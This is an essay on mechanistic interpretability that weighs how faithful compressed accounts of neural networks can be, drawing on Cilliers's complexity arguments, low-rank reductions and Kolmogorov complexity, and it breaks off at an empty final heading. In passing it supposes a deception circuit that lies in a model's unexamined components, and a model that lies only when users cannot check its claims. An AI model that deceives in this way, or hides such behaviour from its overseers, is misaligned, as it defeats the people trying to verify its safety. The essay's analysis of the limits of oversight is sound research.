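# Faithfulness and compression in mechanistic accounts of neural networks

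## What a mechanistic account of a network is and what it leaves out

A mechanistic account of a neural network describes some of the network's internal parts and how they produce a particular behaviour. The account is shorter than the network, usually much shorter, and the remainder is everything it leaves out. The research field that produces such accounts is called mechanistic interpretability. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the field aims to understand the mechanisms behind a network's decisions well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it.

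The field exists because developers design a network's training process, not its mechanisms. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well, and researchers then have to work out how those numbers produce its behavior. Sharkey and colleagues compare this to reverse engineering an engine or a piece of software by breaking it into parts, guessing what each part does, and testing the guesses.

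### The parts of a network

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a constant to each result, and then applies a simple nonlinear step to each number separately. One common step, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Without the nonlinear steps, any stack of layers would reduce to a single matrix multiplication plus a constant. The entries of the matrices are the network's parameters, or weights, which stay fixed once training ends. The numbers computed between input and output are its activations, which change with every input. A neuron is one position in a layer's list of activations.

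Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself; each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. If h stands for the vectors before a layer, then, leaving aside a rescaling step, the vectors after it are

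h + A(h) + M(h + A(h)),

where A is the attention step and M is the MLP step (for "multilayer perceptron"). The attention step consists of several heads running in parallel. Each head copies information from some tokens' vectors into another's, and one set of weights settles which tokens it copies from while a different set settles what it copies. The MLP step treats each token's vector on its own: a matrix, a nonlinear step, a second matrix. Elhage and colleagues worked mostly on small models with no MLP layers at all, and admitted that they had had much less success in understanding those layers.

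Because every component adds to the same stream, the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all the heads and MLP layers. Each output depends on what earlier layers have added, so studying the terms one at a time can miss this dependence.

Heads and neurons are often poor parts to name in an account, though they are the obvious ones, because a single neuron may respond to unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, give the example of a neuron that is active for images of both cats and cars. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, usually as directions in the space of activations. The favoured explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things is superposition, in which the network stores more features than the space has dimensions, so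 the features overlap.

Superposition can let two neurons represent three features, each with its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two. If one feature is present at full strength, reading along its own direction gives 1, and reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero, so all three readings are correct. If two features are present at once, each reads 0.5 where it should read 1. The arrangement therefore causes little error as long as features are rare and seldom occur together. It is less certain how far large language models work this way. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition as a hypothesis in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, and point out that neurons can respond to several unrelated features for other reasons.

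A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is said to carry out one behaviour. Researchers usually test such a claim by ablation, which means replacing a component's output with zero, its average, or its value on some other input, and seeing what changes. Some researchers also build a simpler substitute for part of the network, such as a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, and write their account of the substitute.

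### Three kinds of omission

An account can leave components out. It can also describe the components it does include inaccurately, and it can rest on a set of inputs that misses some of what the network does. A small invented network has room for all of this. It takes four counts from a restaurant review: words of praise (p), words of complaint (c), exclamation marks (e) and quoted phrases (q). It has three neurons:

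- neuron 1 = ReLU(p − 2q)
- neuron 2 = ReLU(1.1c)
- neuron 3 = ReLU(0.2e)

The output is neuron 1 minus neuron 2 plus neuron 3, and a positive output means "recommended". Suppose a researcher concludes that neuron 1 counts praise, neuron 2 counts complaints, and the network classifies a review as "recommended" whenever praise outnumbers complaints. She tests this account on 200 short reviews, none of which quotes anyone, and it matches the network's classification on 196 of them.

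The four misses come from neuron 3, which the account omits. For a review with two words of praise, two of complaint and three exclamation marks, the account predicts no recommendation, because the praise does not outnumber the complaints. But the network's output is 2 − 2.2 + 0.6 = 0.4, which is a recommendation. Accounts of real networks can have similar gaps. In an example from Barez and colleagues, an analysis may establish that a certain MLP layer retrieves facts about Paris but miss the other routes by which the same facts reach the output.

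The account includes neuron 2 but describes it slightly wrongly, because it omits that the neuron multiplies its count by 1.1. This error never changes the verdict on a short review, so checking verdicts on short reviews cannot reveal it. On a longer review with twelve words of praise and eleven of complaint, the network computes 12 − 12.1 and gives a negative verdict, while the account predicts a positive one. Labels for real components simplify in much the same way. If a head puts nine tenths of its attention on the previous token and a researcher calls it a "previous-token copier", the label leaves out where the other tenth goes.

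The account also leaves out the effect of quoted phrases, even though neuron 1 matched it exactly on all 200 reviews. Suppose a new review says that the website promised "superb food and charming staff" and that the soup was cold. It has two words of praise, both inside one quoted phrase, and one complaint. The account predicts a recommendation, but neuron 1 gives zero and the output is −1.1. Testing another thousand reviews of the same kind as the first 200 would not have exposed the problem. Researchers have reason to worry about this in practice. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) write in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers typically find circuits using a narrowly defined prompt format, and that it is unclear how well those circuits generalise.

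Anyone can read the three formulas and repair the restaurant account to include the factor of 1.1, the exclamation marks and the quoted phrases. The repaired account is then identical to the network, so it compresses nothing.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

"Recommend when praise outnumbers complaint" is also attractive because it sounds right, like how a person might do the job. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on distinguishing this quality, plausibility, from faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an interpretation is to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output.

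Jacovi and Goldberg invent a case in which an explanation helps users without being faithful to the model. A system highlights the words in a text that supposedly mattered to a model's answer. When the answer is right, it highlights random content words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users who trust the model when the highlights look sensible will do better at their task, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. They conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

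A plausible guess about how a real network works can be wrong. Sharkey and colleagues recall a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using a method built on Fourier transforms. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect. The plausible guess would have been that the network adds and carries, as people do.

A test of faithfulness must be one that an explanation can fail because of something in the network. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites an example from Adebayo and colleagues (2018), who randomised a model's weights and checked whether the explanations changed. If a method's explanations stay the same, they explain nothing about the model, however sensible they seem.

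Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, because an interpretation is an approximation, which by definition loses information and will differ from the model on some inputs. This doesn't hold for every short description. If a network has a neuron that never fires, a description that omits the neuron is shorter and still exact. But the argument seems right for the accounts people actually write, so the question becomes how faithful an account is, and on which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

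### Behaviour and mechanism

The word "faithful" is also ambiguous. An account may be faithful to a network's behaviour, meaning that it gives the same outputs, or to its mechanism, meaning that it does so for the same internal reasons. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, cites sorting algorithms as the classic example of different methods that produce the same result.

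Both programs sort a list of whole numbers from 0 to 9. The first, selection sort, finds the smallest item and swaps it to the front, then does the same with the rest of the list, so that 3, 1, 2 becomes 1, 3, 2 and then 1, 2, 3. The second, counting sort, tallies how often each digit occurs, here one 1, one 2 and one 3, and writes the digits back out from the tally, without ever comparing two items. The two programs give identical outputs on every such list, so an observer who sees only inputs and outputs cannot tell which one is running.

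Someone who can change a program's internal state can immediately tell counting sort from selection sort. If they add one to counting sort's tally for 2 halfway through, the output is 1, 2, 2, 3, which has an extra item. Overwriting an item in selection sort can put a wrong number in the list, but it cannot make the list longer. The programs also differ on new kinds of input. Selection sort can handle 2.5, while counting sort has no tally for it. An observer who used one program to describe the other would therefore predict every output correctly until someone changed the internals or the kind of input, and people often want a mechanistic account for exactly those cases.

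Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the work they surveyed relies on the opposite assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They state this assumption but don't defend it. Models that use the same process do make the same predictions on the same inputs, but the sorting programs show that different processes can also produce identical outputs.

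Research on circuits has mostly measured behaviour. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe a circuit's faithfulness as how well it replicates the full model's performance. This is a reasonable first measure. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) treats matching the model's behaviour as necessary for matching its algorithm, but states that no unified framework exists for measuring the algorithmic match directly.

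Networks trained on the same task may settle on different mechanisms, which would make their behaviour a less reliable guide to how they work. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) give some evidence for this in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. They trained 30 small recurrent networks (networks that feed their own state back in at each step) to track whether the number of ones so far in a binary sequence was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then replaced the activations of a few hidden units with those from a different input, and looked for the smallest set of units that would make the output follow the replacement more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four.

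They found similar variation among language models with the architecture of GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is the field's standard test case. Models that differed only in their random training seed were equally accurate at picking the right name to complete a sentence, but their circuits differed in size, with some needing two attention heads and others three at a threshold of 95%. These counts depend on the threshold, and the number of heads is a crude measure of mechanism.

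In another experiment, He and colleagues built two networks whose inputs and outputs follow identical statistics at a chosen delay. One has feedback among its four units, and the other is a simple chain. Trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay cannot tell the networks apart, however many are run. Recording a single interior unit can tell them apart with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

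### The size of the remainder

The account of the restaurant network covered two of its three neurons. Accounts of real networks cover a far smaller share. A language model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. A published circuit fits on a page, which holds perhaps 3,000 characters. At one character per byte, the weights would fill about 47 million such pages.

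A mechanistic account can be much smaller than the network it describes, even for GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards. *MechRL* (2026) counts 144 attention heads, twelve MLP layers and roughly 32,000 connections between them in that model. The smallest set of heads that He and colleagues found sufficient for the name-completion task in GPT-2 small has three heads. In two larger models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, they certified fact-recall circuits of exactly two and three heads.

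The comparison is not entirely fair, because the page describes one behaviour and the 140 gigabytes produce all of them. Most of the weights may well have nothing to do with the behaviour in question, but this is uncertain. Barez and colleagues call the step from a network to a human-readable account inherently lossy, and say that it remains unclear how much the step discards or how much the discarded part matters. They reason that estimating the loss would require understanding the network's own representations and computations, and people write accounts because they lack that understanding.

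What a mechanistic account leaves out matters most when people rely on the account for reassurance. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports that it found no circuit for deception. The report could be accurate even if the circuit is in the other 70%. Anyone who relies on a mechanistic account is always in a similar position, usually with far less than 30% examined, and needs a justification for ignoring the rest, which the account alone cannot provide.

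## The argument that nonlinear systems cannot be compressed

One argument that we can never know what is safe to leave out of a model predates mechanistic interpretability and concerns complex systems in general, such as brains, languages and companies. In *What Can We Learn From a Theory of Complexity?*, first delivered as a talk in 1999, the South African philosopher Paul Cilliers reasons that anyone who models a complex system has to leave out some factors and, because the system is nonlinear, can never know whether those factors were really insignificant. If he is right, and if a trained network is a complex system in his sense, nobody can know that what a mechanistic account leaves out is safe to ignore.

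### Cilliers's premises

Cilliers argues that the behaviour of a complex system depends more on how its elements interact than on what any of them contains. The system has many elements, each of which may be simple. An element may interact directly with only a few neighbours, but the effects spread, feed back on themselves and leave traces that alter later behaviour. Any one behaviour therefore depends on relationships throughout the system, and a model has to include all of them to predict that behaviour accurately.

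These relationships are also nonlinear, so additivity fails. In a linear system, the combined effect of two causes is the sum of their separate effects. If a spring stretches 2 cm under one weight and 3 cm under another, it stretches 5 cm under both, so an engineer can study each weight alone. But two medicines that are each harmless can be dangerous together, and studying them one at a time will never reveal the danger. Cilliers concludes from the failure of additivity that complexity is "not compressible", meaning that no smaller set of interactions can represent the full set. According to a post on the Cognitive Edge website, a large system of linear elements, by contrast, can usually be reduced to a much smaller equivalent. In *Rules and Complex Systems*, Cilliers adds that any simpler model leaves something out, and that nonlinearity prevents the modeller from predicting how much the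 missing part matters.

Cilliers's remaining premise is that complex systems are open. A company, for example, deals constantly with suppliers, customers and regulators, and it is hard to say where the company stops and its surroundings begin. *Why We Cannot Know Complex Things Completely* argues that the elements of a complex system interact so richly that each has a short route to the outside, so the whole system is in a sense close to its boundary. An exact model would have to cover every interaction, past or present, within the system or with its environment. Nobody can build that, so people have to choose what to include, and Cilliers thinks that calculation alone can't settle the choice. He calls such choices ethical, meaning only that they can't be justified objectively and that whoever makes them is responsible for them.

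### What Cilliers concedes

Cilliers thinks complex systems are worth modelling. He writes that their structure is robust rather than chaotic, and that researchers should do all the calculation they can. He also thinks we have to leave things out to understand a complex system, because a complete model would be as hard to interpret as the system itself. He would therefore accept that the restaurant account in the previous section is shorter than the network, but he would object if the researcher claimed, after 200 short reviews, to know that the neuron she left out was unimportant.

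Another of Cilliers's concessions weakens the argument more. He distinguishes complex systems, such as a mayonnaise, from complicated ones, such as a jumbo jet, which may have many parts but which people can model accurately, at least in principle. But he has sympathy for the view that "complex" is only a word for what nobody can model yet, and he allows that a complex system may turn out to be "nothing more than extremely complicated". An accurate model would then be possible in principle, however impractical.

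Other philosophers have made the same point. Spurrett (1999), reviewing Cilliers's book on complexity, observed that his own old laptop was complicated by Cilliers's standards, yet could run a neural network, which the book treats as complex. A single object would then be complex under one description and complicated under another. Cilliers later granted that the networks in practical use probably do reduce to rules. Van der Merwe (2023), in *Collapsing the Complicated/Complex Distinction*, argues that the difference is one of degree. Even a car, one of Cilliers's examples of a complicated system, rusts and wears unpredictably as it interacts with its surroundings. Van der Merwe concludes that systems are complex at every level, at least down to the quantum level.

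That conclusion doesn't support the case against compression. Mechanics repair cars using manuals that omit nearly everything about a car, and the repairs mostly work. If cars are complex, then people can sometimes safely ignore most of a complex system, and they can't tell whether it is safe in a given case just from knowing that the system is complex.

### Whether nonlinearity prevents compression

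The equation y = x1² + 0.01·x2, where x2 lies between −1 and 1, is nonlinear because of the square. An account that drops x2 and gives y as x1² is never wrong by more than 0.01.

The equation y = x1·x2, with the same range for x2, is also nonlinear, but an account that drops x2 by fixing it at zero, the middle of its range, captures none of the variation in y. It predicts that y is always zero, even when x1 is 50 and x2 is 1, which makes the true value 50.

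Cilliers could fairly object that x1 and x2 don't interact in the first equation, so their effects simply add. But an omission can also make little difference when the variables do interact. In y = x1² + 0.01·x1·x2, with both variables between −1 and 1, the effect of x2 depends on x1, so additivity fails, yet dropping x2 changes y by at most 0.01. So the failure of additivity doesn't determine how large an error an omission causes.

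In this last equation, the error from dropping x2 depends on the range of x1. If x1 can reach 1,000, the error can be as large as 10, though this may be acceptable because y is then about a million. The premise about open systems matters here because someone who does not know how large x1 can get cannot put a limit on the error. Openness causes trouble even without nonlinearity. In the linear equation y = x1 + x2, a researcher who has never heard of x2 cannot tell how large her error may be.

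The claim that nonlinear interactions have no smaller representation is false as a general rule. Suppose y = (x1 + x2 + … + x1000)². Expanding the square gives 1,000 squared variables and 499,500 products of two different variables, so every variable interacts with every other. Yet y depends only on their sum, which is a single number. Linearity doesn't guarantee a short description either. If y is a weighted sum of 1,000 variables with random weights, an exact account generally needs all 1,000 weights.

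So nonlinearity shows that an omission may matter, but not that it does. A researcher therefore can't rule out that a part matters by studying it in isolation. The argument is also a serious problem for anyone who has only a record of what a system did. Richardson (2002), in *Methodological Implications of Complex Systems Approaches to Sociality*, points out that very different nonlinear models can fit the same observations and then diverge wildly elsewhere. For example, suppose y is measured at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 and equals x each time. The formulas y = x and y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) both fit perfectly, but at x = 4 the first gives 4 and the second gives 28.

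Richardson writes that the only way to choose one such model over the others would be to test it in every possible context, which is absurdly impractical. He contrasts this with a linear world, where a model that fits some of the data will keep fitting, but that assurance comes from assuming that the world is linear. Richardson also calls this picture an extreme case and accepts that a linear model of a complex system is sometimes perfectly adequate.

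Someone who has the equation is in a much better position than someone who has only the measurements, because they can work out how much error dropping a term would introduce if they know the range of the inputs.

### Large nonlinear systems that do compress

Small equations prove little about systems with thousands of interacting parts, but physicists have studied such systems directly. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers, 2022) examines systems in which each part's rate of change depends on its own state and on a weighted sum of the other parts' states, with the weights stored in a matrix. Any matrix is a sum of patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. If only a few singular values are large, the parts respond mostly to a few shared signals.

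The extreme case has one shared signal. Suppose that a system has 1,000 parts, that s = v1·x1 + … + v1000·x1000 is a weighted total of their states, and that each part changes at the rate

dxi/dt = −xi + h(ui·s),

where h can be any nonlinear function and ui is the part's sensitivity to the total. Multiplying each equation by vi and adding them all up gives

ds/dt = −s + v1·h(u1·s) + … + v1000·h(u1000·s).

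The right-hand side contains no variable except s, so the total follows its own equation exactly and can be computed without tracking the 1,000 separate states. Thibeault and colleagues prove more generally that, for a class of systems that includes recurrent neural networks, r equations can replace the original thousands without error if the matrix has r patterns of nonzero strength.

Most reductions are not exact, but they derived an upper limit on the error. In the simplest linear case, if a reduction keeps the n strongest patterns, its error relative to the size of the state is at most σ/√n, where σ is the strength of the strongest pattern left out. For nonlinear systems, σ is multiplied by a measure of how sharply the parts respond to one another, and the limit includes a further term for each part's response to its own state. A researcher who knows the equations can therefore calculate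 a limit on the error from an omission before making it, a kind of knowledge that Cilliers thought nobody could have.

Real networks can often be reduced this way. Thibeault and colleagues collected 679 of them, including maps of nervous systems, food webs and social networks, and found that the singular values usually fall quickly. The stable rank, a common measure of how many patterns matter, was generally below 10% of the number of parts. Their reduced equations reproduced the onset of an epidemic in a high-school contact network of 327 people, as well as hysteresis, a dependence on past states, in a model of a worm's nervous system.

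The limit applies to the rate of change at a given moment, and small errors in a rate can build up over time. Ten per cent of the variables in a large system may still be too many for anyone to follow, and Thibeault and colleagues warn that careless use of the method can oversimplify a system. The reduced equations also tend to be more complicated than the originals. In the epidemic model, people infect each other in pairs, but in the reduced version the product of two variables drives a third, which is a three-way interaction that the original model does not contain. Cilliers's strict claim fails, but he was partly right, because reducing the number of variables can complicate the relationships among them.

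A related line of work asks which of a model's parameters matter. Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, measured how much a model's predictions change when its parameters shift slightly. If δθ stands for the shifts, the change in the predictions is

ds² = Σ g(μ,ν)·δθ(μ)·δθ(ν),

where s now measures the distance between two sets of predictions and g is a table of sensitivities known as the Fisher information matrix. In models from several sciences they found a few combinations of parameters that mattered a great deal, followed by a long series in which each mattered much less than the one before. The least important combinations that they plotted mattered about 100,000 times less than the most important. Physicists call such models "sloppy", and Quinn and Abbott (2021), in *Information geometry of multiparameter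 models*, describe them as common in physics, biology, economics and engineering.

Machta and colleagues use particles that hop along a line to show where the sloppiness comes from. For example, one rule might move a particle one place left or right at each step, with equal chances. Another might leave it in place three quarters of the time and otherwise move it two places left or right. After one step, the two rules produce clearly different results. After 100 steps, about 8% of the particles are back where they began under either rule, and the rest have spread out in nearly the same bell shape. By then only the average drift and the spread of a single hop matter, so a description can leave out every other detail of the hopping.

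These particles do not interact, which makes them the easy case, but Machta and colleagues found much the same in the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each influence their neighbours. Their version had 13 parameters. When they recorded every magnet, the parameters did not form the long hierarchy of importance seen in other models. As they recorded fewer magnets, spaced further apart, two combinations of parameters, corresponding to the temperature and the external magnetic field, stayed important while the others faded.

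Neither system was sloppy when the researchers observed it in full detail. Whether a detail can be safely omitted therefore depends on both the system and what someone wants to predict. Machta and colleagues add that many sciences lack the clear gap between small and large scales that is convenient in physics.

### Describing the system in other terms

The philosopher Lee McIntyre argued in 1998 that systems are complex only under a given description. Another description may always reveal simpler regularities, he argued, and the job of science is to look for it. Cilliers quotes and answers this passage.

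A gas is the standard example of a nonlinear system that has a short description. A litre of air contains about 25 billion trillion molecules, and their collisions are highly nonlinear and too numerous for anyone to follow. Yet a short equation, the ideal gas law, relates the air's pressure, volume and temperature without describing any individual molecule.

Cilliers grants that McIntyre's reply is useful but suspects that it treats descriptions as mere instruments, of which there are endlessly many, so that McIntyre will struggle to explain why any of them is true of the world. But descriptions can be tested against the world. A gas law that got pressure wrong, for example, would disagree with gauge readings. Cilliers also thinks that McIntyre separates the world from our descriptions of it too cleanly. He may be right, but this has little bearing on whether a simpler description exists.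 The weak point in McIntyre's reply is that he claims only that a better description is always possible. Somebody still has to find one for the system in question and show that it works.

Israeli and Goldenfeld did this for some very simple systems in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. They studied cellular automata made of a row of black and white cells that all update at once, each according to its own colour and the colours of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules. Some produce patterns so intricate that the physicist Stephen Wolfram conjectured there is no faster way to find the state after a million steps than to run every step.

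Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks, discarded some of the detail in each block, and looked for a rule that the simplified blocks would follow on their own. For every possible starting row, running the original automaton and then simplifying had to give the same result as simplifying first and then running the new rule. They succeeded with 240 of the 256 automata, and could not tell whether they failed on the other 16 because of limited computing power or for some deeper reason.

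Rule 146, for instance, produces patterns that look random. But if the cells are grouped into blocks of three, and a block counts as black only when all three of its cells are black, the blocks follow a simple rule. A block will be black three steps later exactly when it and both its neighbours are black now. Checking all 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 combinations of three neighbouring blocks confirms this.

They discarded two kinds of detail. The first had no effect on anything later. Changing the second could alter the original pattern without limit in space or time, but the sequence of simplified blocks stayed exactly the same. This is awkward for Cilliers, who treats the possibility of large effects as a reason to distrust an omission. An omitted detail can have very large effects without changing the answer to the question someone is asking.

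However, a simple description can also be useless. Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, so there is no general shortcut for predicting it. But Israeli and Goldenfeld found a simplified version that is trivial to predict. It tracks only whether a block of five cells is 01010, which never happens after the first step. The prediction is always correct, but it is useful to almost no one.

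Cilliers makes the more modest claim in *Rules and Complex Systems* that a complex system contains patterns of every kind, from stable to fleeting, and that no method guarantees in advance that a given pattern will last. That still seems true. Israeli and Goldenfeld had to search for their simplified rules, and they could be certain of them only because they could check them against the original rule.

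### Idealisation in science

Scientists often leave out things they know are there, or deliberately describe them falsely. Philosophers call this idealisation and disagree about what makes it legitimate.

Michael Strevens's difference-making account in *Depth* (2008) allows an explanation to drop or distort a factor that makes no difference to whether the thing to be explained occurs. For example, a textbook derivation of Boyle's law, which says that halving a gas's volume doubles its pressure, may assume that the molecules never hit one another. Each molecule in ordinary air has billions of collisions a second, but the law comes out the same with or without them. The false assumption therefore does no harm, and it even shows the reader that collisions do not affect the law.

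In *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), Angela Potochnik argues that scientists often ignore causes that make a difference, because they are interested in one causal pattern among many. A biologist may explain an animal's behaviour by the advantage it gives in natural selection and ignore the genes that also influence the behaviour. Will Fleisher applies the same thinking to AI in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). Critics had objected that explaining an opaque system with a simpler approximation gives only a rationalisation, because the simpler system works differently. Fleisher replies that idealised models in science also misrepresent their targets and still provide real understanding.

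A false or partial model can provide understanding, and Cilliers never denied it. He worried about how to know which omissions are harmless, and Strevens and Potochnik offer less help with that. Under Strevens's test, a researcher must establish that the omitted details make no difference to the behavior being explained. Physicists can do this for Boyle's law by putting the collisions between molecules back in and showing that the law still holds. Researchers would have to do the equivalent for a neural network. Potochnik's standard is hard to use when people want reassurance about a network, because an account could meet it and still miss a circuit for deception.

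### The case for studying networks from the top down

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott apply the complex-systems argument to mechanistic interpretability. They describe today's AI models as complex systems, with countless weak nonlinear connections among their many components, and doubt that anyone can reduce such systems to simple mechanisms. They add that models this large are unlikely to have short explanations, that compression loses edge cases, and that years of interpretability work have produced little.

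Cilliers recommended accepting the limits of one's knowledge. Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend that researchers begin with a network's higher-level properties and work from the top down. They point out that meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and that few psychologists explain a person's behaviour by adding up the contributions of neurons.

They favour representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons. In a simple version, a researcher runs a model on honest and dishonest statements, averages the activations at some layer for each group, and subtracts the dishonest average from the honest one to get a direction in activation space. The researcher can then estimate honesty by measuring how far a new activation lies along this direction. Adding the direction to the activations may also make the model's output more honest. The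 AI Frontiers essay credits such methods with making models more honest and more resistant to attack, and with removing knowledge that people could misuse.

The comparison with weather gives the argument less support than it seems to. Physicists know why forecasters can ignore individual molecules. Even a small volume of air contains so many that its temperature and pressure are steady averages. Nobody has shown that the details of a neural network average out in the same way. Forecasting is also still quite mechanical, since computers divide the atmosphere into cells and calculate how air, heat and moisture pass between them. The example is a good argument for choosing the right level of description, but a mechanistic account written in terms of features is already well above the level of single weights.

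Hendrycks and Hiscott also note that models often behave much the same overall after researchers remove entire layers. They infer that single components reveal less than the organisation among them. But if the behaviour persists without a layer, a description of that behaviour can perhaps omit the layer too, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a short account at any level.

A top-down account probably omits at least as much as a circuit account. If a layer's activations have 4,096 dimensions, an honesty reading reduces them to one number. It leaves out the other 4,095 directions, how the network produced that value, and what later layers do with it. A circuit account identifies some of those steps.

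One advantage of the top-down account is that a reading taken from the residual stream includes the effects of all earlier components, even those nobody has identified. If an unknown attention head pushes the model towards dishonesty along the measured direction, the circuit account will omit it, but the honesty reading will still change.

A later layer might produce a lie only when the honesty reading (x1) is low and some other direction (x2), perhaps one for "the user can't check this", is also active. The output then behaves like x1·x2, so a researcher who measures only x1 cannot reliably predict it. If she added the honesty direction and the output changed, she would confirm that x1 matters on the inputs she tried, but she would not learn that x2 exists.

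## Three senses in which a network might resist compression

People who call a neural network incompressible may mean that it has no short description, that nobody can predict its behaviour faster than by running it, or that no description of it would fit in a human mind. Cilliers's argument touches on all three, but each claim needs different evidence, and a system can resist compression in one sense but not the others.

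The logistic map takes a number x between 0 and 1, replaces it with 4x(1 − x), and repeats. That rule describes the map completely, but any error in the starting number roughly doubles at each step, on average, so someone who knows the number to ten decimal places will lose track of the sequence after about 33 steps. By contrast, a table of a million random bits almost certainly has no description shorter than its 125 kilobytes, but anyone who wants the 731,204th bit can look it up.

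Short descriptions can also be hard to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of a zip file, which is shorter than the original file but doesn't obviously make it easier to understand.

The logistic map is a slightly misleading model for a network because it has a shortcut. If the starting number equals sin²θ, the value after n steps is sin²(2ⁿθ), so a mathematician can jump straight to step 1,000. Prediction fails because she doesn't know θ to the roughly 300 decimal places this requires, whereas someone studying a network knows the input exactly. Rule 110, the cellular automaton from the previous section, is a closer comparison, since it has a tiny rule and an exactly known starting row but no general shortcut.

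### The shortest possible description

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it for every input. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, because a program in one language can run in another with a translator added, and the same translator works for every program.

A function that always returns 0 has very low complexity. A random table of a million bits almost always has a complexity of about a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than tables. Fewer than one table in 1,000 can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the table itself.

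No algorithm can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every function. Writing a short program for a function proves that its complexity is low, but failing to find one does not prove that the complexity is high. It is therefore much easier to show that most random tables have no short description than to show that a particular trained network has none.

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) uses this measure to argue that simple explanations of complex models must contain errors. K(f) is the complexity of a model f, and K(g) is the complexity of an explanation g, which is itself a function meant to match the model's outputs. Rao proves that if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, the two functions differ on at least one input. If g matched f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could be no larger than K(g), which contradicts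 the assumption.

The proof is correct, but its conclusion follows almost directly from the definition. K(f) is the length of the shortest exact description, so any shorter description is inexact. The relevant limit is also the length of the shortest program for the model, not the size of its weights. If a one-gigabyte program could compute exactly what 140 gigabytes of weights compute, a one-gigabyte explanation could be perfect.

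The theorem guarantees a worst-case error, meaning an error on at least one input. Rao also claims that the average error must be above zero, but this can fail when some inputs never occur. Suppose a model accepts whole numbers from 1 to 2,000,000. It returns 0 for the first million and reads its answers for the rest from a random table. If users only enter numbers from the first million, the explanation "always 0" has an average error of zero, even though it is about a million bits simpler than the model.

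Rao argues that this kind of case leads to a contradiction. One could rebuild the model from the simple function plus a list of corrections for the inputs that never occur, and Rao assumes that the result would be shorter than the shortest program for the model. Here the list of corrections is itself a million bits long, so there is no contradiction. However, it is a strong assumption that these inputs never occur. The restaurant account ignored quoted phrases, which did no harm until someone quoted a website.

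How large the error must be is a separate question. Suppose a model always outputs the same number between 0 and 1, with a million random decimal digits. An explanation that keeps only the first ten digits is wrong on every input, but by less than one ten-billionth. Rao's general lower limit on the worst-case error is the smallest gap between two different possible outputs. For a classifier, this means at least one wrong label. When outputs vary continuously, the smallest gap is zero, so the limit doesn't require any error.

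Rao's figures for how error depends on length need care. One is that any explanation even slightly shorter than a random yes/no table will almost always be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. But an explanation that stores 90% of the table and answers "no" to everything else would be wrong on only about 5%. The proof adds up the chances that each possible explanation happens to match the table well, and there are too many long explanations for the total to stay small. As far as I can tell from the arithmetic, the proof supports the figure of a quarter only for explanations shorter than about 18% of the table.

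Rao describes a method that works for any smooth function. It divides the range of each input into pieces and records one output value for every cell of the resulting grid. With ten pieces per input, two inputs require 100 values, but 100 inputs require 10¹⁰⁰. Rao infers that models with many inputs are especially hard to explain. However, the grid gives only an upper limit on the length needed, because the method has to work for even the worst smooth function. The average of 100 inputs is also a smooth function, and a few words describe it exactly, so it contradicts the lower limit that Rao states for all such functions.

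Rudin (2018) had already put a similar view more bluntly in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*: "Explanations must be wrong." She reasons that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, and nobody would need the original.

This is true of the function but not of its description. The squared sum of 1,000 variables from the previous section equals its expanded form everywhere, but only the squared sum is short enough to fit on a line. Rudin allows for this in a parenthesis, saying that the original model would then count as interpretable. So her "must" applies to models that have no short exact description, and the dispute is over whether a given network is one of them.

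### The argument from size

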